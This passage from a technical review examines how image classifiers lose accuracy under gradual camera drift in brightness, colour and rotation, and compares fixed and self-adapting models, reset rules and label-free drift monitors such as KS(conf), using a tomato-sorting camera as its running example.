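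That end point seems surprisingly mild for ordinary object recognition. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports tests of networks trained mostly on colour photographs from ImageNet. For 76 networks, converting the test photographs to grey changed accuracy very little, as did then reducing their contrast to 20%.

The experimenters chose those 76 networks from a group of 88 by excluding 12 that scored below 50% on the low-contrast grey pictures. The excluded networks included AlexNet and several small networks of the kind that might run on a cheap device. The selection therefore favours networks that are more accurate on grey pictures, and an operator shouldn't assume that a small classifier would do equally well.

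Partial fading should usually reduce accuracy less than complete fading. When Hsiung and colleagues searched for the most harmful saturation factor for each picture, within a range of 0.7 to 1.3, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 3.6 points. Applying any single factor from that range to every picture should reduce that network's accuracy by no more than this, provided the search came close to the worst values.

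But judging ripeness depends on colour, so complete loss of saturation would remove the main clue, as it did in Lengyel and colleagues' test with coloured digits. None of these experiments measures accuracy at levels between full colour and grey for such a task, so they don't show how much fading a tomato sorter could tolerate.

A classifier can also depend on saturation by accident. *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media* (2025) examines eardrum photographs that doctors use to diagnose middle-ear disease. The researchers gave a simple model only the standard deviation of each picture's saturation. On pictures from Chile, the model had an AUC of 0.89, meaning it ranked a random abnormal ear above a random normal one 89% of the time. It scored 0.87 on pictures from Ohio without retraining. A model trained and tested on pictures from Türkiye, where saturation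 was less closely related to the diagnosis, scored only 0.52, barely better than guessing.

Lighting or camera settings probably created the pattern in Chile and Ohio. A network trained on those pictures could learn it without anyone noticing, and its accuracy at launch would look excellent. If fading halved every saturation value, the standard deviation would also halve, and a classifier that relied on it would start to label diseased ears as healthy. The study doesn't test this, but fading could harm a classifier this way even if its designers thought it used only anatomy.

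Tissue slides provide some evidence of how a real saturation difference affects accuracy. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* reports a test on Camelyon17, a collection of slides from five hospitals, in which networks were trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from another. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 71.1% right at the new hospital, and a network designed to handle saturation shifts got 83.9%. Saturation probably accounts for a good part of that gap, but hospitals also differ in how they prepare and scan slides, and the ordinary network's score had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across five training runs.

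### Rotation

Cui and colleagues also tested both CLIP versions on MNIST digits rotated by up to 80° in steps of 10°. Random guessing among the ten digits would be right about 10% of the time.

| Angle | CLIP-ResNet-50 | CLIP-ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| 10° | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| 20° | 40.9% | 37.6% |
| 30° | 31.3% | 28.1% |
| 40° | 22.7% | 21.4% |
| 50° | 16.8% | 18.5% |
| 60° | 13.4% | 17.1% |
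| 70° | 14.0% | 15.8% |
| 80° | 13.4% | 13.9% |

CLIP classifies handwritten digits poorly even when they are upright. The paper attributes this to the digits' lack of texture and to how little they resemble CLIP's training images. When the digits are rotated more than 50°, the accuracy curves flatten mainly because accuracy is already too low to fall much further.

The ResNet-50 version lost 1.6 points of accuracy over the first 10°, 7.0 over the next 10°, and 9.6 over the 10° after that. The ViT version followed almost the same pattern. If the packing-house classifier had a similar curve, a 3-degree slip of the mount would lower its accuracy very little, but a second slip of the same size would lower it more. The steps are too coarse to show how accuracy changes between 1° and 9°, where most slipped mounts would be.

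Hsiung and colleagues' search covers that range for photographs and gives a loss of 7.9 points for rotations of up to 10°. This probably overstates the loss from a slipped mount, because a slipped mount tilts every picture by the same angle. But a mount rarely slips by rotation alone, and *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) cites earlier findings that slight rotations combined with slight shifts can cause many errors in deep networks.

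The wording of CLIP's phrases also affects how much accuracy it loses when digits are rotated. Using 80 phrasings for each digit reduced the ResNet-50 version's loss at 30° from 18.2 points to 11.5, with little change in its accuracy on upright digits. For the ViT version, the extra phrasings raised accuracy on upright digits from 45.1% to 56.8% but increased the loss at 30° from 17.0 points to 21.5. An operator who changes only the text therefore needs to measure the response curve again.

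Large angles come from a different kind of accident, such as a technician putting the camera back on its side after cleaning it. Li and colleagues' digit classifier was trained for its task, unlike CLIP, but its accuracy still fell from 99% to 46% at 60°. A network that adapts can still read the tilted digits. Cui and colleagues tested a version of CLIP-ResNet-50 that updated itself as the angle increased, and it scored 66.5% at 80°, compared with 13.4% for the fixed version.

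Some classes become impossible to tell apart at particular angles. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, an N turned by 90° looks like a Z, and a plus sign turned by 45° looks like a multiplication sign. Confusion between 6 and 9 can't account for much of the loss in the table, since the rotation stops at 80°. Cui and colleagues report accuracy for all ten digits together, so their figures don't show which digits CLIP confused.

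In some inspection tasks, even a small camera rotation can make a classifier confuse the classes. Suppose a classifier rejects bottles whose labels are more than 3 degrees off level. If the camera rotates by 3 degrees, a straight label looks just like one at the limit. No classifier can tell the two apart without something else in the frame, such as the edge of the conveyor belt, to show that the camera has moved.

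### Augmentation inside and outside the trained range

The losses from hue shifts come largely from outdated training, and augmentation removes most of them. Lengyel and colleagues trained the same networks in three ways: without colour augmentation, with AugMix, and with colour jitter. AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture, such as rotated or translated ones, and colour jitter changes colours at random. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original pictures, then average accuracy over all hue shifts.

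| Collection | Ordinary training | AugMix | Colour jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.8% → 13.4% | 75.5% → 16.0% | 68.8% → 68.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5% → 55.6% | 82.3% → 68.7% | 80.6% → 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% → 85.3% | 94.1% → 88.0% | 93.0% → 92.9% |
| ImageNet | 69.7% → 54.7% | Not tested | 69.4% → 67.1% |

Colour jitter nearly eliminates the loss, while AugMix removes only some of it. On flowers, AugMix raises accuracy on the original pictures by almost 9 points but leaves the network nearly as vulnerable to hue shifts as before. Hu and Shi found a clearer benefit for tints, where an AugMix-trained ResNet-50 was more accurate than the ordinary one on their coloured sheets. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* describes how networks trained to withstand one kind of distortion tend to overfit to it and do poorly on others. An operator therefore needs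 to know which changes a classifier's augmentation included, not just whether it had any.

The range of a change matters as much as its type. In another experiment, *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits with random hues between 0° and 240°. The network was 98.5% accurate on new digits with hues from that range, but averaged 42.6% on digits with hues from the remaining third of the colour wheel. Each digit's colour was unrelated to its label, so a shape-based task doesn't guarantee tolerance to new colours. Accuracy on the new hues had a standard deviation of 22 points across the three training runs, so two networks trained the same way, with almost the same accuracy at launch, could differ widely in accuracy on a new hue.

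The same researchers trained a network on computer-drawn scenes in which the object, walls and floor took colours from half of a ten-colour palette. It made no errors on new scenes with those colours. Accuracy fell to 48.7% when everything took colours from the other half, and to 73.3% when only the object did. Familiar surroundings seem to have helped, but a drifting camera changes how the object and its surroundings look together.

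Lighting shows a similar gap. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* also reports a test on small NORB, a collection of grey photographs of toys under six lighting conditions. A ResNet-18 trained under the two middle conditions scored 91.7% on new pictures taken in the same light, 62.3% in the two dimmer conditions and 66.1% in the two brighter ones. These losses are much larger than CLIP's at moderate intensities. The lights also changed position, so new shadows may have caused some of the errors. The training pictures also covered little variation in lighting.

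Geng and colleagues' networks, trained on copies of images scaled in brightness, handled brightness factors far below any a working lamp would produce. Cui and colleagues didn't vary the training in their rotation test, so we can't tell from it how much training on rotated pictures would help.

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) argue in *Tempora* that augmentation can't cover every combination of real-world changes. They cite a ResNet-50 that scores 76.1% on ImageNet but 18% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. (Schneider and colleagues' figure was higher, at 39.2%, probably because it averages over all five severities while the 18% refers to the harshest one.) The argument is strong for a phone app that may receive any photograph, but weaker for a camera fixed above a conveyor belt, where an engineer can predict that the lamp will dim and the mount may sag, and can train for both. Sreeram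 and colleagues accept that safety-critical systems may train on changes their designers anticipate. Other changes, such as a new shadow or a smear on one side of the window, are harder to anticipate.

Augmentation can also reduce accuracy. Colour jitter lowered accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 pictures from 71.3% to 69.2%. Lengyel and colleagues found that jitter made it impossible to solve the test where the network had to name both the digit and its colour. The packing-house engineer can safely vary brightness and angle over a wide range, but has to keep hue changes smaller than the difference between a ripe tomato and a half-ripe one.

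### Large-scale pretraining

Pretraining means training a model on a large general collection before applying it to a particular task. The hope is that training on pictures from millions of different cameras will make the model tolerate changes in any one camera. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* cites a large comparison in which classifiers trained on more diverse data were typically more robust. But CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures, and its accuracy still varied with both brightness and rotation.

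The network's design also seems to matter. Both CLIP versions learned from pictures with text, but at a light intensity of 1.75, which overexposes the image, the ResNet-50 version lost 21.5 points and the ViT version, a transformer, lost 12.0. The two lost almost the same amount for rotations up to 30°.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether the features inside such models carry information about rotation. The researchers rotated handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection covering many alphabets, by nine angles from 10° to 90°. They passed each original and its rotated copy through the part of a pretrained model that processes images, then trained a linear classifier to identify the angle from the two sets of features. Guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time. The classifier succeeded 83.1% of the time with CLIP's features and 93.3% with those of DINOv2,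 another widely used pretrained model. With CLIP's features, it recognized even 10° rotations 91.3% of the time.

A tilt as small as 10° is clearly detectable in the features, so pretraining has not made them independent of angle. The tilt may still cause no errors, because a final layer could learn to ignore the change. CLIP loses only 1.6 points at 10° of rotation, which suggests that small changes in the features often do little harm. A fair test of pretraining would put the same network through the same sweep with and without pretraining. Cui and colleagues' comparison is not such a test because both of their classifiers are pretrained.

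### The change that costs 5 or 10 points

The table below shows how much drift it takes to lower each classifier's accuracy by 5 and 10 percentage points, compared with its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Most entries are ranges because the experiments varied the drift in steps. A five-point drop is a larger share of the correct answers for a classifier that starts at 50% than for one that starts at 90%.

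After two years, the packing house's estimated drift is a brightness factor of 0.92 and a rotation of 3 degrees, well short of every brightness and rotation threshold in the table. This is reassuring only if the tomato classifier's curves resemble these and neither change worsens the effect of the other.

| Change | Classifier and pictures | Starting accuracy | 5-point loss | 10-point loss | Source |
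|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter | CLIP-ResNet-50, CIFAR10-Light | 68.8% | Just below × 1.25 | × 1.25 to × 1.5 | Cui and colleagues |
| Brighter | CLIP-ViT-B/16, CIFAR10-Light | 89.2% | × 1.25 to × 1.5 | × 1.5 to × 1.75 | Cui and colleagues |
| Darker | CLIP-ResNet-50, CIFAR10-Light | 68.8% | × 0.5 to × 0.25 | × 0.5 to × 0.25 | Cui and colleagues |
| Darker | CLIP-ViT-B/16, CIFAR10-Light | 89.2% | Just above × 0.25 | Beyond × 0.25 | Cui and colleagues |
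| Rotation | CLIP-ResNet-50, MNIST | 49.5% | 10° to 20° | 20° to 30° | Cui and colleagues |
| Rotation | CLIP-ViT-B/16, MNIST | 45.1% | 10° to 20° | 20° to 30° | Cui and colleagues |
| Hue | Small network, CIFAR-10 | 92% | Somewhere below 108° | Somewhere below 108° | Li and colleagues |
| Saturation | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | Probably outside × 0.7 to × 1.3 | No figure | Hsiung and colleagues |

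## Measuring accuracy over a long drift

A fixed classifier's response curve and the drift schedule show how long the classifier will remain accurate enough to use. If its accuracy becomes unacceptable at a tilt of 6 degrees and the mount slips by 1.5 degrees a year, the classifier will be usable for four years. A model that updates itself has no single response curve, so to compare it with a fixed classifier, evaluators run both through a whole drift sequence and record their accuracy throughout.

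### Summarising a run

Suppose someone tests the packing-house classifier at installation and every six months afterwards, and it scores 92%, 91%, 89%, 84%, 75% and 61%. The table shows four ways to report these scores.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | The score at each reading | 92, 91, 89, 84, 75 and 61% |
| Mean accuracy | The average of all the readings | 82% |
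| Final accuracy | The last reading | 61% |
| Time to the accuracy floor | When a reading first falls below the lowest accuracy the operator accepts | Fourth reading (18 months) for a floor of 85% |

The mean is easy to compare between models but does not show when accuracy fell. A classifier that scored 82% at every reading would have the same mean, yet it would be below the 85% floor from the first day. The mean also depends on when the test stops. Over the first four readings it is 89%, although accuracy is down to 61% a year later.

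The mean also may not equal the share of tomatoes sorted correctly. If the second, fourth and sixth readings fall in the harvest season, when three times as much fruit passes the camera, the share is closer to 80%.

For an operator, the most useful measure is usually how long accuracy takes to fall to the lowest level they can accept. With a minimum of 80%, this classifier lasts until the fifth reading. Operators have different minimums, so publishing every reading lets each of them apply their own.

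### How much of a drop is noise

A test on a limited number of pictures gives only an estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is p and the test uses n pictures, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 pictures and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, so a one-point drop between two readings may be noise. In the invented run, the fourth reading is 84% with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the true accuracy could still be above the 85% floor. By the fifth reading, 75%, the true accuracy is almost certainly below it.

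Testing a fixed classifier on edited copies of the same pictures at every step reduces sampling noise in the measured change in accuracy. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 pictures falls from 90% to 89% because the classifier now misclassifies 15 pictures it used to get right and correctly classifies 5 it used to get wrong. The standard error of the change is about √20 pictures, or 0.45 percentage points. With two separate sets of 1,000 pictures, it would be about 1.4 points.

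Frequent testing also leads to false alarms. If the true accuracy stays at 86%, a test on 1,000 new pictures gives a score below 85% about one time in six. Over ten such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 80%. An operator can wait for two low scores in a row before acting, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 3% for any given pair of tests.

### Fifteen steps with and without updates

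In Li and colleagues' study of hidden attacks, accuracy fell over fifteen steps from 99% to 46% on rotated digits and from 92% to 74% on hue-shifted photographs. These figures are averages over five separately trained networks that were not updated.

The researchers also fine-tuned networks at every step, continuing the training on labelled pictures with the latest amount of drift. These networks stayed at about their original accuracy. By the end, they were roughly 53 points more accurate than the fixed networks on the digits and 18 points more accurate on the photographs.

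That benefit required a lot of labels. Each update made five passes through half of the original training set, which is 25,000 pictures for CIFAR10. At that rate, someone in the packing house would have to grade 25,000 tomatoes by hand for every update.

Updates can also lower accuracy, even with correct labels. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. The networks kept their accuracy at a rate of 0.01, but at 0.5 the photograph network was only 60% accurate after fifteen updates, 14 points worse than if it had never been updated. The digit network finished at 91%, still far better than without updates. Raising the rate gradually to 0.5 and lowering it again during each update avoided most of the damage, and the two networks finished at 91% and 99%.

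### Cats, dogs and orchard insects

Kargar, Zorbas and colleagues (2025), in *Concept drift mitigation on resource-constrained IoT devices via self-learning*, tried to get the benefit of updating without needing labels. Their method runs on a microcontroller with a camera. A small network, MobileNetV2, turns each picture into a list of features. They replaced the final layer, which would normally turn those features into a label, with K-means clustering. This stores one centre for each class and gives a new picture the label of the nearest centre. After each picture, that centre moves slightly towards the picture's features, while the network stays the same.

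One test used about 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, divided into 20 subsets. The first subset was undamaged and used for training, and each later subset had more added noise, blur and colour shift than the one before. The other test used 3,899 photographs that a device in a pear orchard took during 2023. The task was to tell a crop pest, the brown marmorated stink bug, from other insects. These photographs were divided into eight subsets by date and device set-up.

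The table gives mean accuracy over each whole dataset. The long feature list has 1,280 numbers per picture and the short one has two.

| Method | Cats and dogs, long list | Cats and dogs, short list | Insects, long list | Insects, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fixed network | 78% | 77% | 64% | 67% |
| Clustering, never updated | 83% | 82% | 53% | 73% |
| Clustering, updated | 83% | 82% | 53% | 73% |

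Clustering beat the ordinary network in three of the four comparisons, but updating the centres did not change accuracy, rounded to the nearest percentage point, in any of them. A version that used a standard software library's update rule gained one point in one comparison and nothing in the others. Clustering without updates is a fixed classifier, so the gains of five or six points came from replacing one fixed final step with another.

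Kargar and colleagues suggest that choosing the nearest centre works better on unfamiliar pictures than using the final layer. With the short list, both methods separate the two classes with a straight line across the same two-dimensional plot of features, and clustering probably put that line in a better place.

The update rule helps to explain why moving the centres did so little:

new centre = (1 − η) × old centre + η × new features, where η = 0.1 / (n + 1)

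n is the number of pictures of that class so far. After 1,000 pictures, the centre moves only a ten-thousandth of the way towards the next one. Suppose the count starts at zero on deployment and the device processes 12,000 pictures of each class, roughly as many as in the cat and dog test. The centre's original position would still have 37% of the weight in its final position. The first 1,000 pictures, which have the mildest damage, would have 41%, and the remaining 11,000 only 22%. A second constant in the method restrains the centres further.

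Faster updates might not have helped either. If a single feature has the cat centre at −4 and the dog centre at 4, the dividing line is at 0. If blur then pulls the two groups in to −2 and 2, the best dividing line is still at 0, so updating the centres doesn't improve accuracy. Updating helps when both groups shift the same way, say to −2 and 6, because the line should then move to 2. If the damage makes the groups overlap, no line will separate them, and only changing the network's features could.

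The insect results are weaker evidence about camera drift because other things changed too. Dust, dirt and rain on the lens and large swings in temperature affected the pictures, but the numbers of each insect also rose and fell with the season, and the device's set-up changed between some subsets. With the long feature list, clustering scored 53%, slightly below the 54% that always answering "other insect" would score.

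These experiments therefore support choosing a better final step, but they don't support the claim that the device adapts to drift. A different update rule could still help. The clustering method with the short list took 565 milliseconds per picture, compared with 442 for the ordinary network, and used 23% more energy. An operator with a battery-powered camera could reasonably leave the updates out.

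### Digits that keep turning

Updates made a much larger difference in a test of continuous rotation. Hoang, Gupta and Harris (2026), in *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, used 5,620 handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. Their network has an adjustable curve on each connection, where an ordinary network has a single weight. It went through the upright digits twice, then through all the digits eight more times as the angle increased by 0.005 degrees with every picture, reaching nearly 230 degrees.

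One copy of the network received the correct label after each picture and updated immediately, and its accuracy stayed at about 80%. The copy that stopped updating before the rotation started got about 20% right, compared with about 10% for guessing. Hoang and colleagues calculated accuracy over the latest 1,000 pictures, during which the digits turn by 5 degrees, so each reading lags slightly behind the drift.

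The 60-point gap overstates how much updating the network would help with a real camera. A mount that slips 3 degrees in two years turns the image only as far as the test does in the first 600 of its roughly 45,000 rotating steps. Recent labels also let the updated network tell a 6 from a 9 near 180 degrees, which a network trained only on upright digits can't do.

The updated network was also shown the same digits on every full pass, each turned about 28 degrees further than on the previous one, so it may have partly memorized individual digits. New handwriting at every angle would have been a stricter test.

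### Adapting models that end up worse than fixed ones

Images from a deployed camera normally have no labels, so a model that adapts to them has to rely on its own predictions. This can work well over short periods. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared adapted and unadapted networks on CIFAR-10-C. An adaptation method called Tent raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% on the mildest image corruption and from 56.5% to 81.4% on the most severe.

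Tent adjusts some of the network's weights after each batch so that its predictions become more confident. In mathematical terms, it lowers the entropy of the predicted probabilities p:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the network is certain. It doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. If a network starts to label too many tomatoes as damaged, Tent can make it more confident in that mistake, so it labels even more of them as damaged.

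*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) defines a model as collapsing when its probability of predicting some classes falls towards zero, even though those classes continue to appear in front of the camera. This can happen quickly. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) ran Tent through a series of corruptions without resetting it. Tent's accuracy declined rapidly after the first three types and eventually reached 0%, even on uncorrupted images.

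Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built Continuously Changing Corruptions to find out how common collapse is. Under their simpler definition, a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. Each run contains 7.5 million damaged ImageNet pictures, which would take 87 days at one picture a second.

Every picture has two kinds of damage. One slowly fades while the other grows, in quarter-steps of severity. To set the difficulty, the researchers measured a fixed ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 pictures for each combination of damage, then chose paths through these combinations that kept its accuracy close to 34%, 17% or 2%. For each difficulty, they used three speeds of change and three orderings of the kinds of damage. Because the fixed network's accuracy stays level, a decline in an adapting model's accuracy can't come from harder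 pictures.

The table shows mean accuracy over nine runs at each difficulty. All the networks are versions of ResNet-50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculated normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
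| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every update, which is supposed to prevent collapse. ETA learns only from pictures that the network is confident about and that differ from earlier ones, and EATA adds a penalty for moving too far from the original weights. RDumb is ETA with all the weights restored every 1,000 updates.

Press and colleagues tested eight existing methods on ResNet-50, and six were less accurate than the fixed network on at least the medium and hard runs. EATA was more accurate than the fixed ResNet-50 on those runs, but with a transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium runs, against 42.0% for the fixed version. Even RDumb was slightly less accurate than the fixed network for one transformer on the hard runs.

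Shorter tests did not show much of this. On an older sequence a tenth as long, ETA averaged 43.8% accuracy and the fixed network 18.0%, with no sign of collapse. On individual kinds of damage, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 pictures, or within four hours of installation at one tomato a second, and then slowly declined.

These runs differ from the ageing of a typical camera because the fixed network starts with at most 34% accuracy and stays there, whereas a typical camera's classifier starts out accurate and gets worse. The results are a warning about leaving a model to update itself for months without supervision, but they don't show how often collapse would follow from a lamp that dims by a few per cent a year. The gains on CIFAR-10-C were smallest for mild damage, however, so an operator whose classifier has lost only a point or two has little to gain in return for the risk.

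### When to reset an adapting model

Restoring the original weights removes accumulated errors but also discards anything useful the model has learned since. In work from 2026, researchers look for better ways to choose when to restore the weights.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset a model when its predictions become unusually concentrated in a few classes. They average the network's raw scores over a batch, convert the averages to probabilities and calculate

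C = Σ p log p

With three classes, C is −1.10 when the probabilities are equal and −0.39 when one class has 90% and the others 5% each. The method triggers a reset when C exceeds its running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, because errors in self-generated labels tend to corrupt those first. The further C is above the average, the more layers it restores.

Lim and colleagues' resets helped most on the hard runs of Continuously Changing Corruptions. ROID, an adapting method that blends its current weights with the original ones, scored 12.5% without resets. Regular full resets raised this to 15.4%, and Lim and colleagues' resets raised it to 22.2%. They report this 6.8-percentage-point gain over full resets as a 44% improvement. On the easy runs, ROID scored 49.9% without resets, 49.7% with full resets and 51.4% with Lim and colleagues' resets.

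The benefit of regular resets depends on the timing of the drift. Lim and colleagues modified one hard sequence so that each kind of damage lasted for a random length of time. On the original sequence, regular resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. On the modified one, they lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0%, while the new method reached 21.6%. The test used only one order of damage, so the half-point loss may not be meaningful, but the earlier gain clearly disappeared.

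*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions change suddenly. One version tracks the running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy H, and resets all the weights when |H − μ| / σ exceeds a threshold of about 2.5. On the medium runs, average accuracy was 16.8% for the fixed network, 41.6% with regular resets and 44.2% with this version. The gain over regular resets is therefore 2.6 points, although the paper's conclusion gives it as 3 to 5.

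The gain was 5.7 points for the fastest drift, 1.5 for the middle speed and 0.5 for the slowest. A lamp fades far more slowly than any of these, so the running mean would have time to follow it and a threshold of this kind might never trigger. On average, versions of Mishra's method that only partly restored the weights were no better than regular resets.

Reset rules designed for hundreds of classes can also fail on a small task. In *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), the model stores one example per class and resets when it assigns more than a quarter of these examples to the same class. With 1,000 classes, a healthy model assigns 0.1% of the examples to each class. The packing house has three classes, so a healthy model would assign a third of the examples to each and the rule would trigger constantly. Lim and colleagues' rule could trigger a reset during an ordinary run of ripe tomatoes,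 although they found that extra resets caused by unbalanced batches did more good than harm.

### What a fair comparison needs

A test of whether updating a classifier beats leaving it alone needs fresh images at each step, a baseline that stays completely fixed, an updated baseline, several speeds and orders of drift, and repeated runs. The main tests above meet these conditions to different degrees.

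| Test | Images at each step | Updated model | Speeds and orders | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Same originals, edited further | Uses labels | One of each in the fixed-network test | Five networks |
| Kargar and colleagues, cats and dogs | New photographs | Uses no labels | One of each | Ten repeats |
| Hoang and colleagues, digits | Same digits in every pass | Uses labels | One of each | No spread given |
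| Press and colleagues | New crops and damage, from a limited set of photographs | Uses no labels | Three of each | Nine runs per difficulty |

Fresh images matter because an adapting model can learn the test pictures themselves. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) showed models the same paintings, clip art and sketches many times and found that CoTTA kept improving. On Continuously Changing Corruptions, the benchmark by Press and colleagues, CoTTA fell well below the fixed network. The two tests also use different kinds of image, so repetition may not fully explain the different results. Press and colleagues' benchmark repeats photographs too. A run of 7.5 million images uses each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set about 150 times, though with different crops and damage.

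An evaluator with few labelled pictures can avoid this problem by copying the adapting model at each step, testing the copy and then deleting it. The 2022 experiment used this method to check accuracy on the original kind of image. The working model never processes the test pictures, so the evaluator can reuse them at every step and keep the lower noise of a paired comparison.

A software fault can make a fixed baseline look much more accurate than the classifier an operator actually has. Sreeram and colleagues point out that many adaptation programs delete the stored normalisation statistics when they start, so the network recalculates them for every batch even when it is supposed to be frozen. In Press and colleagues' results, recalculation alone raised accuracy by 8.5 points on the easy runs and 10.6 on the medium ones.

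The updated model also needs careful implementation. Press and colleagues report 8.7% accuracy for EATA on the hard runs, well above their fixed network's 1.5%. Lim and colleagues reran EATA on the same benchmark in a common code base and got 0.8%, below their fixed network's 1.3%, so the method counts as stable in the first paper and collapsed in the second. Including a simple alternative, such as regular resets, helps to show whether a more elaborate method is worth using.

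Tests need to include several drift speeds and orders of changes because a method may suit only one of them, as regular resets did. An adapting model's final accuracy may depend on whether the lamp dims before or after the mount slips.

Repeating a run shows how much the result varies by chance. SLR, one of the methods Press and colleagues tested, averaged 22.2% accuracy on the easy runs, plus or minus 18.4 points. A single run could have made it look nearly useless or better than the fixed network.

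The test sequence for a camera should also return to its starting conditions, because someone will eventually clean the lens or replace the lamp. A fixed classifier regains its original accuracy as soon as the original conditions return, but an adapting model may not. Tent's accuracy, for example, fell to 0% on undamaged pictures.

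## Estimating the damage without labels

The tests described so far measured accuracy on labeled pictures, but a deployed camera's pictures have no labels. The packing-house operator can see each picture, the classifier's answer and its confidence score, but not which answers are wrong.

Without labels, software can still detect a change in P(X), the distribution of pictures, but *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) points out that it can't detect a change in P(Y | X), the correct labels for given pictures. It could therefore detect a dimming lamp but not a customer's new definition of ripeness.

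Few drift detection methods are designed for images. *Concept drift detection in image data stream*, published in December 2025 by UCD's ASEADOS lab, is what the lab calls the first comprehensive review of the subject. It analyses 14 representative methods and classifies them by properties such as how they handle image features and what causes the drift.

### Image statistics

The simplest monitor tracks summary statistics of the pictures, such as their average brightness or a hue histogram, which counts the pixels in each part of the colour wheel. Suppose pictures in the packing house have an average pixel value of 120 at launch, with a standard deviation of 15 between pictures. The average over 1,000 pictures then has a standard error of about 0.5, so a fall to 110 after two years would be obvious.

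These numbers take little computation and can help identify a cause, since a fall in brightness suggests a problem with the lamp. But they also depend on what is in front of the camera. A delivery of unripe tomatoes moves the hue histogram towards green even when the equipment hasn't changed. If automatic exposure keeps the brightness steady, the operator has to track the exposure time instead. Neither brightness nor hue reveals a tilted mount, because rotation moves pixels without changing their colours. The software could detect a tilt by measuring the angle of something straight in the frame, such as the edge of the conveyor belt.

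### The classifier's confidence

A monitor can also use the classifier's confidence scores, which respond to any change that affects its calculations. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) compares the scores from a new batch of pictures with scores stored at installation. It uses the scores instead of the pictures because each prediction has only one score, while each picture has thousands of values, and statistical tests become unreliable with that many.

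The method has four steps:

1. At installation, while an expert can confirm that the equipment is working properly, run the classifier on a large set of reference pictures and store its confidence scores. This step needs no labels.
2. During operation, collect the scores for a batch of m new pictures.
3. For every confidence level z, calculate F(z), the share of reference scores at or below z, and F_m(z), the same share for the new batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between them: D = max |F_m(z) − F(z)|.
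4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds the threshold θ ≈ √(ln(2/α) / 2m), where α is the chance of a false alarm on each batch.

Suppose 60% of the packing house's reference scores are at or below 0.95, compared with 68% in a new batch. If that is the largest gap, D is 0.08. With 1,000 pictures and α = 1%, the threshold is 0.051, so the monitor raises an alarm. With only 100 pictures, the threshold is 0.16 and the same gap could be due to chance. The formula applies when the reference set is much larger than the batch. Sun and Lampert used 50,000 reference pictures, which a camera taking one picture a second would collect in about 14 hours.

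A false-alarm rate of 1% per batch is too high for continuous use. A camera taking one picture a second fills about 86 batches of 1,000 a day, which would produce nearly one false alarm a day. Raising the threshold from 0.051 to just 0.074 reduces that to about one a year, and the monitor still detects the example above.

Comparing whole distributions of confidence scores works better than watching for a fall in average confidence, because unfamiliar pictures can raise confidence. Sun and Lampert took five networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on photographs of animals outside its categories. The networks were more confident overall on bobcats than on ordinary test pictures, so a test for low average confidence never raised an alarm. KS(conf), which compares the whole distributions, raised one every time with batches of 1,000 and α = 1%.

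They also altered 100,000 ordinary pictures to imitate camera faults.

| Simulated fault | Could KS(conf) detect it? |
|---|---|
| Pixel values halved (underexposure) | Yes with four networks; no with NASNetAlarge |
| Every value moved halfway to white (overexposure) | Yes with four networks; no with NASNetAlarge |
| Rotation by 90°, 180° or 270° | Yes, easily, with all five |
| Left–right mirror image | No with any of them |
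| 1% of pixels stuck at black or white | Yes with most; NASNetAlarge's scores barely changed |
| Mild noise (standard deviation of 5 on the 0–255 scale) | No with VGG19 or NASNetAlarge |
| Red and blue channels swapped | Yes, with moderate batch sizes |

These faults are much larger than typical camera drift. The underexposure test uses a brightness factor of 0.5, while the packing house's factor is 0.92 after two years. The smallest rotation tested is 90 degrees, so the results don't show whether KS(conf) would detect a 3-degree tilt.

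Sun and Lampert measured how often the alarm sounded, but not how much the faults reduced accuracy. NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five networks, may have stayed accurate on the underexposed pictures, leaving the alarm little to detect, but its steady confidence doesn't prove that. When the researchers replaced every pixel with random black or white, NASNetAlarge labelled all the pictures "window screen", with more confidence overall than it had on undamaged photographs.

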